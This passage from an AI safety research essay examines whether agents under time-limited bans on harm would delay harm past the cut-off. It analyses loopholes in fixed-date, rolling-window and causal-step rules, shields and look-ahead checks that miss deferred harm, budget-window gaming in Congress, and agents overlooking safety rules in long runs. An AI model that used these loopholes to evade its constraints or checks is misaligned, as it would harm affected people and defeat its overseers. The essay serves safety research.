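Discounting can also make an agent put off something it is supposed to do. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (Savas, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must eventually move from one state to another, with probability one, at the lowest discounted cost. Staying put is free and moving costs 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted cost of moving is 1 immediately, 0.35 after ten steps, and 0.005 after fifty.

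Whatever date the agent picks, a later one is cheaper. It can't wait forever, because then it would never complete the task. So there is no best plan. Savas and colleagues get the same result for an agent that moves with a fixed probability δ at each step. If β is the discount factor, its expected cost is

δ / (1 − β × (1 − δ))

At a discount factor of 0.9, this is about 0.53 when δ is 0.1 and about 0.01 when δ is 0.001. It approaches zero as δ does, but an agent with δ equal to zero never moves. A small penalty for staying put doesn't help if the agent discounts steeply enough.

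Hutter's agent put off its holiday forever because it had no discount factor. Here discounting causes the delay, because it reduces the cost of later moves but leaves the requirement to move unchanged. A mining company that had to clean up a river "eventually" would have the same reason to delay. Savas and colleagues prove that the agent can always get arbitrarily close to the lowest cost while still completing the task with certainty, but a plan that does so may take an extremely long time.

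The harmful agent can also lack a best plan if its goal doesn't fade at all. *Mixed Criteria*, a handbook chapter by Feinberg and Shwartz, points out that optimal policies always exist in finite models that combine several discounted rewards, but may not exist when one term is the long-run average reward per step. Suppose the agent wants to maximise its average reward minus the fading penalty. If it causes harm at every step from n onwards, its average is 1 however large n is, and its penalty is 500 × 0.90^n. Waiting one more step always improves the result, but never starting would reduce the average to 0.

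### What the proofs assume

The 1994 result on slow-fading terms depends on having finitely many states and actions. In an infinite model, the agent might be able to make ever smaller mistakes. ε₁ could then be zero, and there might be no date by which the slowest-fading term had to outweigh the others.

The result also depends on each term having a constant discount factor. Carmon tried to extend it to other ways of discounting and found a counterexample. An agent can stay where it is for 6 units a step, or give up one step's reward to move somewhere that gives 8 a step. These rewards are weighted by the average of 0.75^n and 0.25^n. The two options are worth the same under the 0.75^n part, so the 0.25^n part breaks the tie, and under it staying is worth more. Carmon then adds a second reward of 100 a step for having moved, weighted by 0.25^n. This reward fades faster than the first one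 overall, but only as fast as the part that broke the tie. It is large enough that the agent moves however late the choice comes, even though staying is better under the slower-fading reward.

A hard cut-off isn't a constant discount factor either. After the cut-off, the theorem isn't needed because the penalty is gone. Before the cut-off, whether the agent delays harm depends on its opportunities, as in the mining example.

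The proofs also assume an agent that knows the probability of every outcome and calculates the best policy exactly. An agent that only comes close to the best total could behave differently in the distant future, where little is at stake. In the worked example, all reward from step 459 onwards is worth less than 1 unit at step 0, so an agent could refrain from harm from then on and still be within 1 unit of the best total. Carmon's construction of a nearly optimal policy assigns arbitrary actions to the distant future. But an agent that refrained throughout would give up 59.6 units, so even a rough optimiser would have a reason to start causing harm long before step 459.

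## Fixed dates, rolling windows and limits on causal steps

The mining company's ban ends on a fixed date, so its agent can wait until year 11 to cause harm. Designers could instead use a rolling window, which bans, at every moment, any act that will cause harm within the next H steps. They could also limit causal steps, which ignores time and bans any act that leads to harm through fewer than k links of cause and effect. Each form permits a different kind of harm, and an agent that searches for its best permitted plan will tend to find one that causes that kind.

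### One mine under three rules

Suppose the company's waste poisons the river as soon as it gets there, and the townspeople then fall ill. The table compares a ban on harm before the end of year 10, a ban on harm within ten years of the act, and a ban on harm in fewer than three causal links.

| Plan | Fixed date | Rolling window | Causal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dump the waste in the river in year 3 | Banned | Banned | Banned |
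| Wait and dump it in year 12 | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| Store it in year 1 behind a dam that lasts eleven years | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Store it in year 6 behind a dam that lasts five years | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |
| Pay a contractor to dump it in year 3 | Banned | Banned | Allowed |

Under the fixed date, the delay the agent needs gets shorter each year. The dam has to hold waste stored in year 1 for ten years, but waste stored in year 9 for only two. From year 11 on, the agent doesn't need a dam.

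The rolling window removes this reason to wait, because the agent can't dump waste straight into the river in year 1 or year 50. But in either year it can build a dam that holds the waste for eleven years. If it starts in year 1 and builds one such dam a year, it will have built eleven before the first gives way in year 12, and nobody will see any harm until then.

If a constraint covers only harms within a set number of causal steps, an agent can avoid it by adding intermediaries. A two-step limit covers an agent that dumps the waste itself, because the dumping poisons the river and the river makes the townspeople ill. Paying a contractor to dump the waste adds a third step, so the constraint no longer applies, although the townspeople fall ill on the same day. The constraint would also not cover the arms dealer in MacAskill and Mogensen's example, because the sale arms the dictator, the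 dictator attacks, and the attack kills people.

The number of links also depends on how someone describes the events. An engineer who leaves out the river counts one link from dumping to illness and two from hiring the contractor, so the rule bans both. An engineer who adds a pipe and an outfall counts four links from dumping to illness, so the rule allows dumping. All these descriptions predict the same illness. Designers could fix the list of events in advance, but the agent would then have a reason to act through whatever part of the world the list divides most finely. The number of links also reveals little about how quickly harm follows. Automated traders can react to one another many times in a second, while a buried drum might take a century to leak.

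### When the check passes but harm is already certain

A rolling rule can also apply to states of the world instead of acts, by requiring that no harm occur within the next H steps. This version covers harm from any source, including something the agent did long ago, so even a slow harm eventually falls within the window.

Research on safe reinforcement learning uses time-limited safety rules. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must not reach an unsafe position within 30 steps, along with a rule that has no time limit, that collisions are never allowed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) requires, at each time t in a run, that every state from t to t + H be safe.

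An agent that passed this check at every step would never cause harm during the run. But passing the check at one step doesn't guarantee that the agent can pass it at the next, because it may enter a state from which every continuation ends in harm, but only after more than H steps. Control engineers call this a loss of recursive feasibility, which is the guarantee that a controller with a permitted plan at one step will also have one at the next.

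*Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (Fink, 2021) demonstrates the failure with a simple simulation. In model predictive control, a controller replans at every step, as Holtman's short time horizon agent does. Fink's controller must bring a moving object to rest at position 0 without letting it go past 10. At each step, the object moves by 0.05 times its speed, and the controller can change the speed by at most 1.

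Fink gives the object's starting position as 7.3, and it is heading for the limit at the top speed of 10. The exact figure is probably 7.25, because an object starting at 7.3 would reach 10.05 even with full braking. From 7.25, an object braking fully moves 0.50, then 0.45, and so on down to 0.05, for a total of 2.75 over ten steps. It stops at exactly 10, so it must brake fully at every step to stay within the limit.

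The controller plans only five steps ahead, with no condition on the state in which a plan ends, and it counts braking as a cost. Fink's equations give these steps:

| Step | Position | Speed | Result of planning five steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.25 | 10 | Brake fully |
| 1 | 7.75 | 9 | Brake fully |
| 2 | 8.20 | 8 | Brake fully |
| 3 | 8.60 | 7 | Brake fully |
| 4 | 8.95 | 6 | Brake slightly less than fully |
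| 5 | 9.25 | Just over 5 | No permitted plan exists |

The plan made at step 4 reached only to step 9, when the object would be exactly at the limit and still moving. This broke no rule, and the objective favored slightly gentler braking. But at step 5 the object had a distance of 0.75 left, just enough to stop from a speed of 5, and it was moving slightly faster than that, so it could not stop in time. The solver reported an error and the simulation stopped. When Fink also required every plan to end in a state from which the object could still stop in time, the simulation ran from the same start without trouble.

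The check can also pass several times after harm has become certain. If the object starts at 7.5 instead, it will cross the limit at step 8 even if it brakes fully throughout. A five-step check passes at steps 0, 1 and 2 and first fails at step 3.

### When a longer look-ahead is enough

In Fink's example, looking eleven steps ahead is enough, even with no condition on the final state. If a plan avoids the limit for eleven steps, the object still has ten safe steps left after the first, and full braking can stop it from any permitted speed within ten steps. More generally, the agent must look ahead at least as far as the time between its last chance to prevent a harm and the harm itself.

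Designers rarely know the longest such gap. Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues write in *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) that a long enough horizon guarantees recursive feasibility, but that in general nobody knows how long it must be, and planning that far ahead may take too much computing time. They simulated a robot arm with three joints and a target close to the first joint's limit. To finish each plan within 4 milliseconds, they limited it to 35 steps, or 0.175 seconds of movement. Without a condition on the final state, the arm broke a limit in 31 of 100 runs. With a heavy penalty for ending a plan in a risky state, it still broke a limit in 31. In a follow-up with 500 runs per method, *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025), Fontanari, Lunardi and colleagues again found that the version without a final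 condition did worse than two methods that constrained part of each plan using an estimate of the safe states.

In *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) write that one way to prove that a controller can do without a final condition is to assume that it can stay within the limits from every permitted state, which is very hard to ensure. Another way drops this assumption but typically needs a very long horizon. Their own method multiplies the penalty on the last part of each plan by a weight. The larger the weight, the more starting states they can prove to be safe.

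This method relies on the controller's goal, which is to bring the system to rest at a safe point. Giving more weight to the end of the plan therefore favours plans that end safely. It wouldn't do so for the mining agent, whose goal gives it no reason to end in a state that is safe for the town.

Random disturbances make guarantees even harder. Knaup and Tsiotras (2024) note in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems* that when disturbances can be of any size, existing methods typically either ignore the most extreme ones or relax the constraints.

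### Shields that look a limited number of steps ahead

A shield is a separate program that blocks an agent's unsafe actions. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the look-ahead version, which works out the possible paths from the current state and overrides any action that would make an unsafe state unavoidable. In one of its illustrations, a robot whose shield doesn't look far enough ahead is certain to fall into a vat of acid. An agent can lose its last chance to avoid an unsafe state while its current state still looks harmless. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) shows two simulated runs that both start inside the permitted region. A backup controller can return the system to safety in one run but can't keep it from leaving the region in the other.

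In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe and Kroening (2021) measured how well a short look-ahead prevents safety violations. They wrote 43 safety properties for Atari games and tested a shield that used the game emulator to look five steps ahead. They called a property shallow if the player could always avoid violating it by acting differently at most ten frames earlier, such as by not firing an overheating gun. With the shield, both agents they tested satisfied all the shallow properties without retraining.

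However, 26 of the 43 properties failed in every run for one agent, and 21 for the other, with or without the shield. One property requires a bowler to hit at least one pin. The ball misses hundreds of frames after the throw, so the shield would have to look that far ahead to prevent a miss. The games allow up to 18 actions at each step, so five steps can produce about 1.9 million sequences and ten steps about 3.6 trillion. The shield usually avoids most of this work by trying the agent's own choice first, but the computation it needs still grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead.

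Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) varied the look-ahead, h, directly in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their shield normally allows an action only if some way of continuing has at least a 95 per cent chance of staying safe for the next h steps. They designed one of their five tasks, Crossroads, to have deferred risk. The agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. In another task, Gravity, the agent must collect rewards near a gravity well without crashing into it.

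| Steps checked ahead | Crossroads: unsafe runs | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe runs | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 125 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 2.7% | 5.21 |

In Crossroads, looking 75 steps ahead was no better than having no shield, while looking 100 steps ahead removed the danger completely. If the risk had been the same at every step, the total risk would have passed 5 per cent within twelve steps, so most of it presumably came near the end of the road. In Gravity, each increase in look-ahead made the agent safer but reduced its reward. A longer look-ahead made little difference to safety in the other three tasks, so its value depends on how late the danger comes.

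The Crossroads agent learned from experience that the dangerous road gave more reward, and its discount factor of 0.9 reduced a penalty 75 steps away to less than a two-thousandth of its full weight. It wasn't trying to get past the shield. The result shows that a limited check can miss deferred harm completely, but it doesn't show that an agent will delay harm to pass the check.

Brorholt and colleagues' shield also does not account for risks the agent has already taken. Suppose a rolling rule allows up to a 5 per cent chance of harm in each window, and an agent takes a separate 4 per cent risk in each of ten successive windows. The agent passes every check, but its chance of causing harm at some point is about 34 per cent.

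### Must the agent stop a harm it has already started?

Suppose the mining agent works under the ten-year rolling window and stores its waste in year 1 behind the dam that will fail in year 12. In year 2, the failure falls within the window. The agent can still repair the dam, but the rule doesn't yet specify whether it must.

On one reading, the rule judges each act at the time the agent performs it. Storing the waste was permitted because the harm was eleven years away, and leaving the dam alone in year 2 is an omission, which allows the harm but doesn't count as doing it. On the other reading, the agent breaks the rule if it could stop a harm it started but doesn't. Most people would judge a smoker this way if he accidentally set a mattress on fire, noticed, and went to sleep in another room. His position differs from that of a neighbour who merely sees the smoke, because he started the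 fire.

The two readings measure the delay from different points. Let a be the time of the original act, p the last time at which the agent can prevent the harm, and h the time of the harm. The rule then permits the harm under these conditions:

- If failing to stop it is a mere omission: h − a > H
- If the agent has a duty to stop it: h − p > H

Since p can't be earlier than a, the duty is always at least as strict. If the agent can repair the dam until year 11, the harm comes eleven years after the act but only one year after the last chance to prevent it. Only the first reading permits this harm. An agent that expects to have to repair the dam will include the cost in its plans. With a discount factor of 0.97, it will still choose the dam if a repair in year 11 costs less than about 25 units. Otherwise it will mine the ordinary seam, and the town is safe in both cases.

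But the duty also gives the agent a reason to make the harm irreversible. If it buries the site in year 1 so that nobody can reach the dam, its last chance to prevent the harm is eleven years before the failure, and even the stricter reading permits the plan. The agent will prefer this if burying the site costs less than repairing the dam. The omission reading instead gives the agent a reason to choose harm that needs no further help from it, such as a machine that waits eleven years and then dumps the waste by itself, since any act that contributed to the harm in the ten years before it occurs would break the rule.

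The duty is also harder to define. Taken literally, a rule that no harm may occur within the next ten years would require the agent to prevent floods and other people's crimes, which could give it a reason to acquire a lot of power. Limiting the duty to harms the agent started avoids this, but requires a record of what it started. In a chain of one-day agents like the trading firm's, the copy running when the dam is about to fail isn't the copy that built it. Unless the duty passes from each copy to the next, later copies can treat the dam as another agent's doing. The duty also depends on what the agent foresees, so an agent that wants to avoid paying for repairs has a reason not to inspect the dam.

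Neither reading covers what the agent should do once it's too late to prevent the harm, and existing systems handle this case in different ways. Fink's controller stops with an error. Giacobbe and Kroening's shield returns control to the original agent, which still counts as safe under their definition of bounded safety because it had no safe path to choose. Brorholt and colleagues' shield allows only actions whose chance of staying safe is within one percentage point of the best available. This restrains the agent while its choices still affect the chance of harm, but once harm is certain, every action has the same zero chance of staying safe, so the shield allows them all. To make the mining agent warn the town, so that fewer people drink the water, designers would need a rule that also measures how much harm occurs.

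## Evidence from human rules with an end date and from current AI agents

People also work under rules that cover only a fixed period, and there are records of how planners responded to some of them. In US federal budgeting, Congress has passed tax laws whose costs fall mostly outside the years the rules cover. This is evidence for the strong claim that planners will change their plans to move harm past a cut-off. At Yucca Mountain, a proposed burial site for nuclear waste, a safety limit also ended before the worst expected harm, but the harm was late because of the waste and the surrounding rock, not because planners delayed it. The evidence from AI agents is more recent and less direct.

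### Costs outside the budget window

Congress judges most changes to taxes and mandatory spending by their estimated effect over the next ten years, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Budget Process Reform Improving Focus on the Long Term*. Budget officials call this period the budget window. Mandatory spending includes programmes such as public pensions, which continue without an annual vote. Government forecasters also publish 75-year projections, but most of the enforceable limits cover ten years or less.

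Auerbach (2006), in *Budget Windows, Sunsets, and Fiscal Control*, argues that a budget window can be too short, which lets legislators shift costs past its end, or too long. A window that is too long includes years for which today's laws mean almost nothing, and legislators can get credit for burdens they place on the same future taxpayers the rules are meant to protect. For example, a promise to raise taxes in forty years could appear to pay for a tax cut today. Auerbach suggests that there may be an optimal length in between.

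The Roth IRA, a retirement account that Congress introduced in 1997, is an example of a cost that can fall outside the window. Savers with a Roth account pay no tax on withdrawals but can't deduct their contributions from their taxable income, as savers with the older, traditional account do in exchange for paying tax when they withdraw. The government therefore collects revenue earlier and gives it up later. Congress also offered tax incentives to people who moved their savings from a traditional account to a Roth.

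Suppose a saver has $10,000 in a traditional account, the tax rate is 20 per cent, and both the account's growth and the government's discount rate are 5 per cent a year. If she leaves the money there for twenty years, it grows to about $26,500 and she pays about $5,300 in tax, which is worth $2,000 today. If she switches accounts now, she pays $2,000 immediately. The government is no better off, but a ten-year estimate shows a gain of $2,000 because the $5,300 the government gave up would have arrived after the ten years ended. Now suppose Congress encourages the switch by reducing her bill to $1,800. The government loses $200 in today's money, but the estimate still shows a gain of $1,800.

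The real law followed this pattern. Auerbach (2008), in *Federal Budget Rules*, reports that official estimates showed the Roth IRA raising revenue within the budget window, even though it permanently reduced the present value of tax revenue (what all future revenue is worth today). He treats this as a subtle case of manipulating timing. But Congress could also have had other reasons to create the account, and Auerbach concedes that it is difficult, if not impossible, to tell which budget changes are real and which only move money between years.

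### When Congress changed the window

The mining example suggested testing the strong claim by changing the cut-off and seeing whether the harm moves with it. Congress has changed its own cut-off several times. In 1985, it set yearly deficit targets, so only a law's effects in the coming year helped to meet the target. In 1990, it replaced these targets with five-year limits, partly to stop legislators from meeting a one-year target by changing when money came in or went out. The Senate adopted a ten-year version in 1993.

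Auerbach compared the laws Congress passed under these systems. Under the one-year targets, much more of the savings came in the year a law passed. In the periods before and after, Congress passed packages that increased the deficit at first and saved money later. He also cites Robert Reischauer's estimate that one-time savings, including asset sales, made up half of the deficit reduction under the one-year targets. Selling an asset brings in cash this year but gives up whatever the asset would have earned or saved later. The farm's myopic agent made a similar trade when it sold the reservoir for 1 unit.

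Legislators therefore seemed to respond to where the cut-off was. However, Auerbach had only three observations from before 1985 and nine from the period of one-year targets. The economy and the parties in power also changed, and nobody knows which laws Congress would have passed without the rules.

The five-year limits originally had a fixed end date. A law passed in the 1991 fiscal year faced limits over five years, but one passed in 1992 faced them over only four, because the period still ended in 1995. Congress set a new end date in 1993 and switched to a rolling five-year period only in 1997. Auerbach gives this as one reason the limits weakened Congress's response to good budget news but didn't eliminate it. When the projected surplus rose by a dollar, Congress legislated about 4 cents of extra spending while the limits were in force and about 12 cents after they had broken down. The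 estimates are too imprecise to establish that the two responses differed.

### Tax cuts written to expire

Another Senate rule, the Byrd rule, applies to the period after the window. It lets senators object to certain proposals that would increase the deficit in those years, and overruling a valid objection takes 60 of the 100 votes. The rule seems to close the gap used for the Roth IRA. But in 2001, President George W. Bush's supporters feared they didn't have 60 votes for his tax cuts, so they wrote the cuts to apply only during the window. The estate tax was due to disappear in 2010 and come back in 2011, when income tax rates would also return to their earlier levels.

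Such an expiry date, or sunset, prevents the later cost only if a future Congress lets the tax cut expire. Brookings' *Sunsets in the Tax Code* argues that letting a tax cut expire is likely to be harder than rejecting a new one. If so, a law that satisfied the Byrd rule still made later deficits more likely. An estimate that leaves out costs after the sunset assumes that Congress won't renew the tax cut, much as the simulations behind some impact penalties assume that an agent will do nothing after its first action.

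In 2003, Republican leaders agreed to limit another tax cut to $350 billion over ten years before they had worked out its details. They added up the yearly costs without discounting, so a ten-year cut could average $35 billion a year and a five-year cut $70 billion. The cut they passed expired about halfway through the window, and they also considered a larger one that would have ended even sooner. Auerbach notes that leaving later costs undiscounted made early, temporary cuts more attractive. Similarly, the harmful agent with an undiscounted limit of 100 used up its whole allowance in the first two steps.

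Brookings says legislators clearly added so many more expiry dates in order to fit tax cuts into a budget total. These dates are better evidence of deliberate planning than the Roth IRA, because legislators had little other reason to schedule the return of a tax they wanted to abolish. But the dates moved costs past the budget window only to the extent that people expected later Congresses to extend the cuts.

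Some scholars defend sunsets as a way to make legislators face the full cost of a law. Forecasters count a permanent law's cost only within the budget window, but they estimate a temporary law's cost again at each renewal. Kysar's *Lasting Legislation* rejects this defence, partly because the baseline, the forecast of what would happen without the new law, can shift. If forecasters assume that a tax cut will continue anyway, renewing it appears to cost nothing. Auerbach is more hopeful, and argues that a well-designed window would remove the incentive to use sunsets to get around budget limits.

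### Ten thousand years at Yucca Mountain

In 2001, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set safety standards for a repository under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the government planned to bury 70,000 metric tons of nuclear waste. For the first 10,000 years, a person living near the site could receive no more than 15 millirem of radiation a year from the undisturbed repository. The Department of Energy, which would run the site, also had to calculate the highest dose people would receive after that, but the EPA set no numerical limit on that dose, as the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain* explains.

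Much of the danger would come after the limit ended. Iodine-129, which is in the waste, has a half-life of 17 million years, so more than 99.9 per cent of it would still be there at that point. In a 1995 report, the National Academy of Sciences said the greatest risk to people might not come until tens or hundreds of thousands of years after burial, or even later. It found no scientific basis for stopping at 10,000 years, and thought scientists could assess most of the site's physical and geological behaviour for about a million years.

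The EPA answered that a projection for so distant a date wasn't reliable enough to regulate by just because a computer model could produce it. It also pointed out that it used 10,000 years for other long-lived hazardous materials, and that many other countries did the same for nuclear waste. The Department of Energy supported the shorter period and called a much longer one "unprecedented, unworkable, and probably unimplementable". The mining agent had a similar interest in when its ban ended, but the department may simply have been right about how difficult a longer period would be.

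Nevada and several environmental groups sued. In *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit struck down the 10,000-year limit because Congress had ordered the EPA to base its standards on the Academy's findings. The court did not decide Nevada's separate claim that the limit was arbitrary, so the ruling doesn't establish that a regulator can never stop at 10,000 years. Physics Today's *Court Rules Against 10 000-Year Radiation Safety Standard at Yucca Mountain* reported that the EPA had to either revise the standard or ask Congress for permission to depart from the Academy's advice.

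The EPA's revised standard, *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), kept the limit of 15 millirem for the early period and added criteria for later times. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which decides whether to license the site, also had to change its rules. Borchardt (2008), in *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years*, asked the commissioners to approve licensing criteria for the later period.

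The time limit in this history excluded most of the harm, but that doesn't show that planners moved harm past the limit. The repository was designed to keep water away from the waste for as long as possible, using metal containers and a thick layer of rock, 1,000 feet above the water table. With or without a rule, the containers would eventually fail and the waste would stay dangerous for far longer. If engineers had chosen a cheaper container because it would last just over 10,000 years, that would be evidence of shifting harm past the limit, more like the mining company's dam.

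The court also had to decide whether anyone could sue over radiation that might not reach them for thousands of years. Ed Goedhart, a member of two of the groups, lived and worked 18 miles from the site. The judges held that the plan to bury the waste near his community was itself enough harm for him to sue. By that reasoning, the mining company would harm the town when it stored the waste behind the dam, not when the dam failed.

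### How far legislators resemble AI agents

The budget cases show that people who know where a cut-off is sometimes plan around it, but legislators differ from AI agents in ways that affect how much we can conclude.

Members of Congress can change their own rules. In 1999, they greatly increased "emergency" spending, which was exempt from the spending limits, although Auerbach says much of it had little to do with emergencies. Later they raised the limits to match their spending. An agent that can't relabel its actions or rewrite its ban has fewer alternatives to delay, so how often Congress shifted costs is a poor guide to how often an AI would delay harm.

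Legislators may also care mostly about the next election. If so, they resemble an agent whose goal ends at or before the cut-off. The Roth IRA is then a case of early-benefit harm, because it improved the estimates immediately and reduced revenue later, and it provides little evidence about late-benefit harm. The 2001 tax cuts are closer to late-benefit harm, since anyone who wanted them to be permanent stood to gain from what happened after the window.

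A law also comes out of bargaining among hundreds of people, many of whom may have wanted it for reasons unrelated to the window. An AI agent could follow a single plan more consistently than a legislature does. But politicians can exploit a deadline without expecting to hurt anyone, and economists disagree about how much harm a deficit does. Politicians who push a budget cost past a deadline wouldn't necessarily do the same with a poisoning.

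### How long a task an agent can complete

The fourth premise of the argument for delay was that the agent can foresee and influence events after the cut-off. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a related measurement, the 50 per cent time horizon. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on a range of tasks and then gave the tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people typically take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes.

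METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* regularly updates these measurements, using more than a hundred software tasks. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the true figure could be much higher.

METR's time horizon measures ability, not how far into the future an agent's goal extends. A model that can do 16 hours of a programmer's work might give no weight to anything that happens after it hands in the result. It could have learned to consider only one step at a time, as an agent trained with MONA does, and still complete a long task. The 16 hours are also how long the work takes a person, not how long it takes the model.

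The measurement is still relevant, because an agent that loses track of a project after an hour can't carry out a twelve-year plan by itself. But software tasks don't require an agent to keep a lease, predict how a dam will age, or remain in operation for a decade. Reliability also matters, because the mining agent preferred the delayed plan only if its chance of success was above about 79 per cent, while METR's headline figure is for tasks that a model fails half the time. METR also reports an 80 per cent time horizon, which covers shorter tasks.

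### When an agent overlooks a rule

An agent can also break a rule late in its work because it has overlooked the rule. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to delete a file of experimental data but to make a backup first. The conversation then moves to other subjects, such as Kyoto's authors and Bauhaus architecture, for 84 messages before the user asks the agent to resume the earlier task and delete the file. The user repeats the backup instruction in only one of the scenario's two versions.

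The researchers wrote 103 scenarios involving email, finance, files, network requests, scripts, and calendars or devices. They tested each scenario with a short and a long history, and with and without the reminder, for a total of 412 cases. They ran each of seven models through every case five times. The long histories contained 56 to 160 messages and about 6,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The scenarios included no user messages or documents meant to trick the agent. Software checked both the agent's actions and the final state of the files or accounts.

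GHOST stands for "Governance Hazard from Overlooked Safety Constraints across Turns". Shen and colleagues count a GHOST event only when the agent, given the same long history, completes the task safely with the reminder and unsafely without it. The middle columns of the table show how often each model completed the task but broke the rule.

| Model | Short history, no reminder | Long history, reminder | Long history, no reminder | GHOST rate |
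|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% | 8.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% | 6.8% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% | 27.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9% | 17.5% | 25.0% | 8.5% |

Most of the models rarely broke the rule after a long history if the user repeated it, or after a short history even if the user did not. They broke it much more often when the history was long and the user did not repeat the rule. This suggests that they did not take the second request as a complete new instruction that replaced the first, since they would then have broken the rule about as often after a short history. Llama-3.1-8B is hard to compare with the others because it made no meaningful progress in half of the runs with a long history and no reminder.

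These failures don't look like planning around a rule, because the agent gained almost nothing by skipping the backup and the rule had no end date to wait for. A reminder would help an agent that has overlooked a rule to obey it. An agent that plans around a rule must already be taking it into account, so reminding it of the exact cut-off might only help it choose when to act. Shen and colleagues note that their comparison doesn't by itself identify a mechanism of forgetting inside the models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) similarly reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs.

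Overlooking a rule can still produce a record that looks like waiting. Suppose an agent has at least a 1 per cent chance of breaking a rule at each opportunity. After 100 opportunities, there is at least a 63 per cent chance that it has broken the rule, and if the opportunities never end, it will almost certainly do so eventually. Shen and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the chance at each opportunity may shrink over time, but not too quickly. If that chance started at one half and halved at every opportunity, the agent would have about a 29 per cent chance of never breaking the rule.

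An agent might therefore behave well for years and then cause harm without having planned to. Changing the cut-off would help to distinguish a forgetful agent from one that was waiting for the ban to end. If designers extended the ban from ten years to fifteen, a waiting agent would tend to delay its harm by about five years, but the extension would give a forgetful agent no reason to fail later.

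Shen and colleagues also built a safeguard, STAR-Guard, which stores a user's safety rules, restores the relevant ones when a task resumes, and checks each action before the agent takes it. It reduced the GHOST rate from 11.5 per cent to zero for GPT-5.5 and from 27.8 to 1.9 per cent for Qwen3.5-4B. Restoring the rules without checking actions reduced the smaller model's rate to 3.7 per cent. But such a safeguard enforces the rule the user gave. If that rule banned harm only before year 10, the safeguard would have no basis for blocking the mining agent in year 12.

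### What these studies leave untested

Neither METR's tasks nor the GHOST scenarios include a ban with an end date, so they can't show whether an AI agent would delay harm until the ban ended. The MONA experiments are closer to this case because agents given ordinary training learned to exploit gaps in what their designers measured, such as easy test cases or a camera they could block. However, none of those gaps came from a time limit.

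A direct test would give an agent a goal with rewards before and after a cut-off, a harmless way to pursue it, and a more rewarding harmful way that the agent could delay by giving up some reward. Researchers would then compare its choices under no ban, bans of different lengths, and a permanent ban. If the strong claim is right, the agent will give up reward to postpone the harm until the ban ends, postpone it longer under longer bans, and choose the harmless plan if the ban is permanent or waiting would lose too much reward. Restating the rule before each decision would reduce the chance that the agent had overlooked it.

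If the agent instead caused no harm under any of the bans, it might have learned to treat the rule as a reason to avoid harm in general. It might also have recognised that it was being tested. To separate harm with early benefits from harm with late benefits, researchers could repeat the experiment with a goal that ended at the cut-off.

If the researchers had supplied the goal in their instructions, even a clear positive result would show only that a model can plan around a dated ban when asked to maximise a long-term total. This would test the model's reasoning, but it would not show that training had given the model a long-term goal of its own. The coin game had the same limitation, because the question specified how many rounds the models would play.

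To learn about a model's own time preferences, researchers would have to leave the horizon unspecified and measure how much the model gives up now for a later result. They would also need to check whether its choices stayed the same when they reworded the question, changed the task, or made the consequences real. A model might choose a larger reward next year when asked, but when working as an agent, act only on what will happen before its task ends.

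## Ways to take away the advantage of delayed harm

Nobody has tested whether an AI agent would wait for a ban on harm to end, but designers can remove the reason to wait either way. The mining company example is useful for testing each remedy, because a remedy can work well against one of the company's two harmful plans and do nothing about the other. Under plan A, the company mines the ordinary seam harmlessly. Under plan C, it waits until year 12 to poison the river (late-benefit harm). Under plan D, it mines at once behind a dam that fails in year 12 (early-benefit harm).

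### Ending the goal before the ban

As the mining example showed, a goal that ends no later than the ban makes C worthless to the agent but leaves D as attractive as before. Such an agent also passes up useful long-term projects, and it might still prepare C for a rival that paid in advance.

Leaving a gap between the two dates is safer than setting them to the same day. If designers want the goal to end in year 10, but training produces an agent that counts results until year 15, a ban that runs through year 30 still covers all of those results. The gap also makes D harder, because the dam must hold for 28 years after the payoff instead of eight.

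A fixed end date may come too early for the task, or leave the agent with years to spare. One proposal lets the agent choose its own end time, T, and charges it for the time it takes:

maximise U(T) − λ × T

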